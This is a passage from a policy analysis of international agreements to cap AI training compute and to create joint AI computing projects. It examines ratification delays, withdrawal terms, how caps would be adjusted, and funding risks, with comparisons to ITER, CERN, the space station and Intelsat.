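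A hostile president could also leave the statute in place and not enforce it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Within days, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the order repeatedly that year. An agency that licensed training runs could achieve the same result by approving every application.

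### How far AI advances during ratification

The US Senate consented to New START eight and a half months after the American and Russian presidents signed it. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and METR uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that rate continued, task length would grow about fivefold in eight and a half months.

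| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's notice period | 4 | 1.1 | 2 times |
| New START, signature to consent | 8.5 | 2.4 | 5 times |
| START II, signature to consent | 37 | 10 | About 1,200 times |
| One presidential term | 48 | 13 | About 10,000 times |

In November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If a treaty signed then waited as long for a Senate vote as New START did, the figure would be about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, by the time of the vote. Senators would be voting on a limit that negotiators had chosen with much weaker models in mind.

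The last two rows illustrate the rate and are not forecasts. METR's tasks are mostly software, and the trend could slow. An effective cap would also slow it, because growth in computation drives part of the progress. But no cap applies while the Senate deliberates. A company that began a very large run during the debate might not breach the interim duty on signatories, since that duty falls on the state. The governments could apply the cap provisionally from signature, but an American president would again lack clear legal power over the companies.

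A fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, better algorithms and data allow a run of a given size to produce a more capable model each year. Suppose that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. To hold the permitted ability steady for five years, members would have to cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 5.5 × 10^21, which is below the level at which monitoring would begin under the original terms. If the halving took four months, they would have to cut the cap to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could perform in 80 minutes.

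Inspectors could not enforce such a low number. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the threshold drops, the search for hidden facilities fails first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. Lowering the cap can therefore extend an agreement's useful life by some years but probably not by decades, unless members also restrict research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

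### Adjusting the cap without a new vote

Members might also want to raise the cap, for instance if safety research showed that larger models were manageable. If every change required a new ratification, the cap would always be out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a lower cap that spends eight and a half months in the Senate will be about twice as high as it should be when it takes effect.

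Most proposals therefore let members change the training threshold themselves. Miotti and Wasil would have them meet at least once a year to review it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Scher and colleagues would let members change the thresholds at any time with the agreement of only a few states, so that the council could act quickly. The EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order likewise left revisions to officials.

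The Senate has let treaty members change binding limits without its approval before, in the ozone treaties, but only for a short list of chemicals. On climate, senators insisted that binding limits come back to them for approval. Many would probably insist on the same for a compute cap, because it would affect some of the country's most valuable companies and perhaps its armed forces. They could also cite the 2006 court ruling against enforcing a decision on methyl bromide by the ozone treaty's members.

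Congress could solve the legal problem with a statute that automatically adopts each new cap, much as the Clean Air Act follows the ozone schedule. Opponents would object that a council on which China had half the votes would then be writing American law. Stan reported that Kratsios has said the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control" for AI.

Supporters of a cap have a different reason to worry about delegation. Finke notes that raising the limit far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. On a council of two, raising it would need Chinese consent, but either member could block a reduction alone. An American president who wanted to be rid of the cap could therefore refuse every reduction and wait for better algorithms to make it meaningless, while the United States remained a member in good standing.

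An automatic schedule would deal with both complaints. The agreement could cut the cap by a stated fraction every six months unless both members voted to stop. Senators would then know the future limits when they voted, and a hostile president would need China's agreement to prevent a reduction. The council could have discretion within a fixed range, say between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and any change beyond it would go back to Congress. If algorithms improved more slowly than the drafters expected, the cap would become stricter than anyone had intended, which would give the next president a better argument for leaving.

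### Elections on one side only

American voters choose a president every four years, while Xi has led China since 2012 and faces no term limit. Chinese negotiators therefore know in advance when the American commitment will be most at risk, but American negotiators have no such date for China.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls a related difficulty the "type shift" problem. As with Martin's signalling theory, costly proof of one president's good intentions may not reassure a rival who expects someone else to be deciding later. The paper considers a US promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but its reasoning also applies to a cap.

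They extend the point to individual leaders, whose aims can change as greater power comes within reach. A government without elections is therefore not necessarily the more reliable partner. Vladimir Putin suspended New START two years after agreeing to extend it. If Xi changed his mind about a cap, other countries would not have the warning that an election campaign provides. The Standing Committee would formally have to approve ending a treaty it had ratified, but it would be unlikely to resist him.

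Suppose that a five-year cap on AI training runs begins in January 2028, that the US president who takes office a year later has a 30 percent chance of leaving it, and that China has a 3 percent chance of leaving in any year. The United States then has a 70 percent chance of staying for the full term, China has an 86 percent chance, and the chance that both stay is 60 percent. China would be as likely as the United States to leave during the five years if its annual chance of leaving were about 7 percent.

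If a partner doubts that the next president will keep the agreement, it will try to protect itself. China might ask for its benefits early, such as looser American controls on chip exports, or keep spare capacity ready in case the cap collapsed. Either step would make the agreement harder to defend in the Senate. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from the breach. Those potential gains could grow as AI improves, so a penalty that deterred a president in 2028 might be too small to deter one in 2032.

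### How soon large runs could resume

Finke based his notice period on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre, but a departing member would already have its buildings, chips and power supply. At the speeds assumed earlier, a single facility with 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them to China. If China's chips were as fast as H100s and were used for training for a month, they could perform about 10^27 operations, more than a thousand times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues.

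Companies would need time to prepare data, test their code and connect the chips for a single large run, but they could legally do much of this during the notice period. With four months' notice, the first large run might therefore start the day the notice period ends. Other members would have the notice period as warning, but little extra time after it.

Monitoring would not slow a departing member much either. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors have continuous access to each facility, while tamper-proof cameras and power sensors monitor what the chips are doing. An operator can shut down a whole site from one point. All of this depends on the host government's cooperation, because a government that had left the treaty could send the inspectors home and turn the power back on.

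The remaining members could restrict the supply of new chips. Only three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. But existing chips would keep working for years, and the countries that host these suppliers would find it much harder to cut off the United States than China.

The United States would gain more than China from an early return to large runs, because American companies own most of the world's frontier chips and Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States also has a change of president already scheduled. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for something beyond four months' warning, such as shared control of the chips.

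## Shared computing facilities under changing governments

A government can keep a promise not to act, such as a compute cap, without spending much. But if it co-owns a computing centre, it has to help pay every year for electricity, staff and new chips, and its legislature usually has to approve the money. Opponents who take office can therefore leave the payment out of the next budget without withdrawing from the agreement.

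When a project is funded annually, each member country's legislature must approve the money every year. The agreement behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, runs for 35 years. If a member's legislature had a 98 percent chance of paying in any one year, the chance that it would pay every year for 35 years would be about 49 percent. A missed payment does less harm than a withdrawal because the next budget can make it up, but the project may have to stop work in the meantime.

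A departing member of a shared facility may claim its share of the chips, and the others can cut off its access to the computing and to any models they have trained.

### Proposals for joint AI projects

Europe already shares computing on a modest scale. LUMI, a supercomputer that opened in Finland in 2022, cost about €200 million. A European Union body paid half, about ten countries paid the rest, and those countries receive computing time in proportion to what they paid.

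Many proposals for AI, including several described by Scholefield and colleagues, would go further and give a joint project a monopoly on the largest training runs. Tolga Bilge would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit any run above 2.5 × 10^25. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve runs above 10^24 for a Multinational AGI Consortium. A government that left such a project but stayed in the treaty could not lawfully take part in the largest runs. If it could leave both at once, it could start training those models itself, so drafters need to decide whether a government may leave one without leaving the other.

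*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allies and companies led by the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar plan and specifies members, shares and votes. The project would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

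The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight countries 15 percent together, and each would invest in proportion to its share. Countries that refrained from large training runs would receive 10 percent, and other investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Half the chips would be in the United States.

Votes would be proportional to equity, so each new American president would inherit a majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would require two thirds of the votes, but the budget is not listed among them, so the United States could apparently cut it alone. Companies would have no votes, so if they bought all 23 percent of the equity available to them, the American share of the votes would be 52/77, just over two thirds and enough to make major decisions alone. The plan's summary guards against this by also requiring two thirds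 of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The draft also has no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention the presumption would be that members could not leave.

Forethought took its model from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, in return for a promise to renegotiate later. Lyndon Johnson's administration made that temporary agreement, and Richard Nixon's administration accepted the permanent one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent.

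Intelsat also depended little on annual votes in Congress, because COMSAT, the private company that held the American share, had raised $200 million from investors, and Intelsat charged for its services. A joint AI project could sell computing in the same way, but it would need far more capital. Forethought expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

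Scher and colleagues propose a ban on large training runs. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help the other members certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. If it tried to build such AI anyway, they could still act against it. One condition for ending the ban is a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Finke points out that if the ban could not end until a particular state joined that project, that state would have considerable influence over how long the ban lasted. A new government there could prolong the ban by not joining.

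### ITER and the budget of 2008

The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER together. Congress authorised American participation in a 2005 energy law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), so the ITER agreement is a congressional-executive agreement for the United States. The American share of construction is about 9 percent, mostly supplied as parts.

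The United States had already left the project once, in 1999, after Congress objected to its cost, size and technical basis. Ending the American work cost only $19.3 million, according to GAO's *Fusion Research* (1999), because the members had not yet started building. The remaining members then designed a smaller and cheaper reactor, and George W. Bush announced in 2003 that the United States would return, as GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) recounts.

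The ITER members signed a new agreement in November 2006. They promised to follow it as far as their domestic laws allowed until it took effect, and any of them could leave during that time on 120 days' notice (Lexaris, 2006). The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) sets much stricter permanent terms. No member could give notice for the first ten years, and the European side, as host, has no right to withdraw. A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction costs, plus a share of the dismantling costs if the reactor is already operating.

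The ITER agreement took effect in October 2007, and two months later Congress cut nearly all US funding for it. Bush had requested $160 million for ITER in fiscal 2008, and the first House and Senate bills had fully funded the fusion programme. The final act provided nothing for the American contribution and $10.7 million for related research. It also barred the Energy Department from moving other fusion money to ITER, according to *ITER* (2008), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics. Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown* reports that negotiators made the cut at the last minute to bring total spending down to the level Bush demanded.

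The cut came from a dispute over total spending that had little to do with fusion, and it did not follow a change of president. The United States remained a member and could not lawfully have left, but it had stopped doing most of what it had promised. *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009) reports that the American team worked with minimal staff until Congress agreed on $124 million for fiscal 2009. GAO later attributed about $544 million of the growth in the estimated American cost to delays, which arose partly because Congress had provided less than requested in some years, so paying late can cost a member more than paying on time.

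The ten years ended in October 2017, nine months after Donald Trump first took office, but he did not withdraw. American funding rose from $62 million in 2017 to $280 million in 2020 (in 2023 dollars), and Congress reaffirmed American participation by statute that year. This fits the idea that strict exit terms keep members in, though the terms could not have forced Congress to pay. Funding is still uncertain because the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposed about $40 million less for fusion (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*).

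### The space station and CERN

The United States joined the International Space Station by executive agreement. The current version, which 15 governments signed in 1998, lets a partner leave at any time on one year's notice and makes every partner's payments subject to the availability of funds. Each partner owns the parts it supplies. If Canada withdrew, it would have to ensure that the United States could keep using its robotic arm, because the station needs it, and the two governments would negotiate compensation.

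The space station project nearly ended in 1993. Bill Clinton had inherited an expensive design from two Republican administrations and ordered a cheaper one. On 23 June, an amendment to cancel the station failed in the House of Representatives by 216 votes to 215. Clinton then brought in Russia, which gave the project a new foreign policy purpose, and a similar amendment failed a year later by 278 to 155.

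Relations between the two largest partners collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That July the head of Russia's space agency said Russia would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028. Russian equipment kept the station in orbit, and American solar panels supplied much of the Russian section's electricity, so neither country could easily run its part alone.

A 1953 treaty established CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members pay in proportion to national income. After the treaty's first seven years, they could leave by giving written notice, which took effect at the end of the following financial year. Spain left in 1969, mainly because of the cost, and rejoined in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that his country would leave, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

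In 1968 Britain refused to help pay for CERN's next large accelerator but remained a member. A Conservative government took office in 1970 and joined the project within months. Because members could decline one machine without leaving CERN, a government could object in a way that its successor could easily reverse.

The United States has never been a member of CERN, but under a 1997 agreement it contributed $531 million in parts and money to the Large Hadron Collider. Russia, another non-member, had several hundred scientists working on CERN experiments, but CERN's member states let their cooperation agreement with it expire in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

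### When a 30 percent member leaves

Suppose four countries open a computing centre in January 2028. They buy 100,000 chips for $3 billion, and running the centre costs $1 billion a year. One country pays 30 percent of both costs, or $900 million for the chips and $300 million a year. In January 2029 a government that opposes the project takes office there and immediately gives notice that it will leave.

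If the contract provides for forfeiture, the country can leave at once but loses its 30,000 chips. If it provides for prepayment, every member paid four years of running costs at the start and cannot get them back. If it requires long notice, the country remains a member for three more years. Under the prepayment and notice contracts, the country may collect its chips at the end of 2031.

| Contract | Running budget in 2029 | Chips | Leaver's access |
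|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeited assets | $700 million | Project keeps all 100,000 | Ends at once |
| Prepaid contributions | $1 billion | Leaver collects 30,000 at the end of 2031 | Lasts until the end of 2031 |
| Three years' notice | $1 billion if the leaver pays, $700 million if it refuses | Leaver collects 30,000 at the end of 2031 | Lasts as long as it pays |

Forfeiture leaves the project with more chips than it can afford to run. The other three countries would each have to pay 43 percent more to keep all the chips running. If they could not, and costs were proportional to the number of chips in use, they could run only 70,000.

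Under the prepayment contract, the project still holds $900 million of the departing country's money when the notice arrives, so the other members have three years to find a replacement. If the chips lose half their value every two years, the departing country's share will be worth about $225 million by the end of 2031, and the other members might buy it. But that country's legislature would have had to approve $2.1 billion at the outset instead of $1.2 billion, which makes joining harder.

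Under the notice contract, a government that has decided to leave must make three more annual payments of $300 million. If it has an 80 percent chance of paying each year, it has about a 51 percent chance of making all three payments. The project could suspend the government's access and claim the debt, but it probably could not collect the money from an unwilling legislature.

Prepayment works only if the money has left the member's treasury. Congress can take back funds that an agency has not yet committed, and presidents sometimes try to do so themselves. In September 2026 Trump moved to cancel nearly $1 billion that Congress had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026).

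### Whether past spending holds members in

The history of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, suggests that heavy spending on a facility does not guarantee that a country will finish and use it. The House voted 280 to 150 to stop funding the collider the day after it spared the space station by one vote. Congress cancelled the collider that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The station had European, Japanese and Canadian partners, while the collider had attracted little foreign money. Partners were not the only difference, since NASA had also spread its contracts across many states.

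A new government cannot recover past spending by staying, so it has more reason to compare future payments with future benefits. For computing, those benefits shrink quickly. In the example, renting 30,000 similar chips for $2 an hour each would at first cost about $526 million a year, compared with the member's $300 million payment. If rental prices halved every two years and the project bought no new chips, renting would become cheaper after about 19 months, in August 2029.

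ITER's magnets should be useful for decades, but only inside ITER. AI chips are useful almost anywhere, so a member that can take its share of them loses less by leaving than an ITER member would. It might also take a copy of the project's models. Forethought proposes encrypting the models and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

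A project with a monopoly would have a stronger hold on its members, since they could not rent what it offered from anyone else. Under Forethought's plan, countries that trained very large models without permission would lose AI-related trade. That threat would be serious for New Zealand but probably weak for the United States, which would have half the project's chips on its territory and many of the companies that know how to use them.

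The host government can also seize the facility, and ownership may give the other members little protection. In March 2022, Russia refused to launch 36 satellites belonging to OneWeb, a company in which the British government held a stake. The satellites were at a Russian-run launch site in Kazakhstan, and OneWeb later wrote them off. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. These might stop a host from using the chips, but the other members could not use them either. If any founder could act alone, an election in any of the nine countries could give a switch to a leader who opposes the project.

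Export controls let a government weaken a project without leaving it. The ITER agreement does not require members to transfer equipment if their export laws forbid it, and a computing project would probably need a similar clause to win American consent. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including Poland and several other NATO members. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The supply of American chips to a shared centre in Poland would have depended on which president was in office, even if every member had kept paying.
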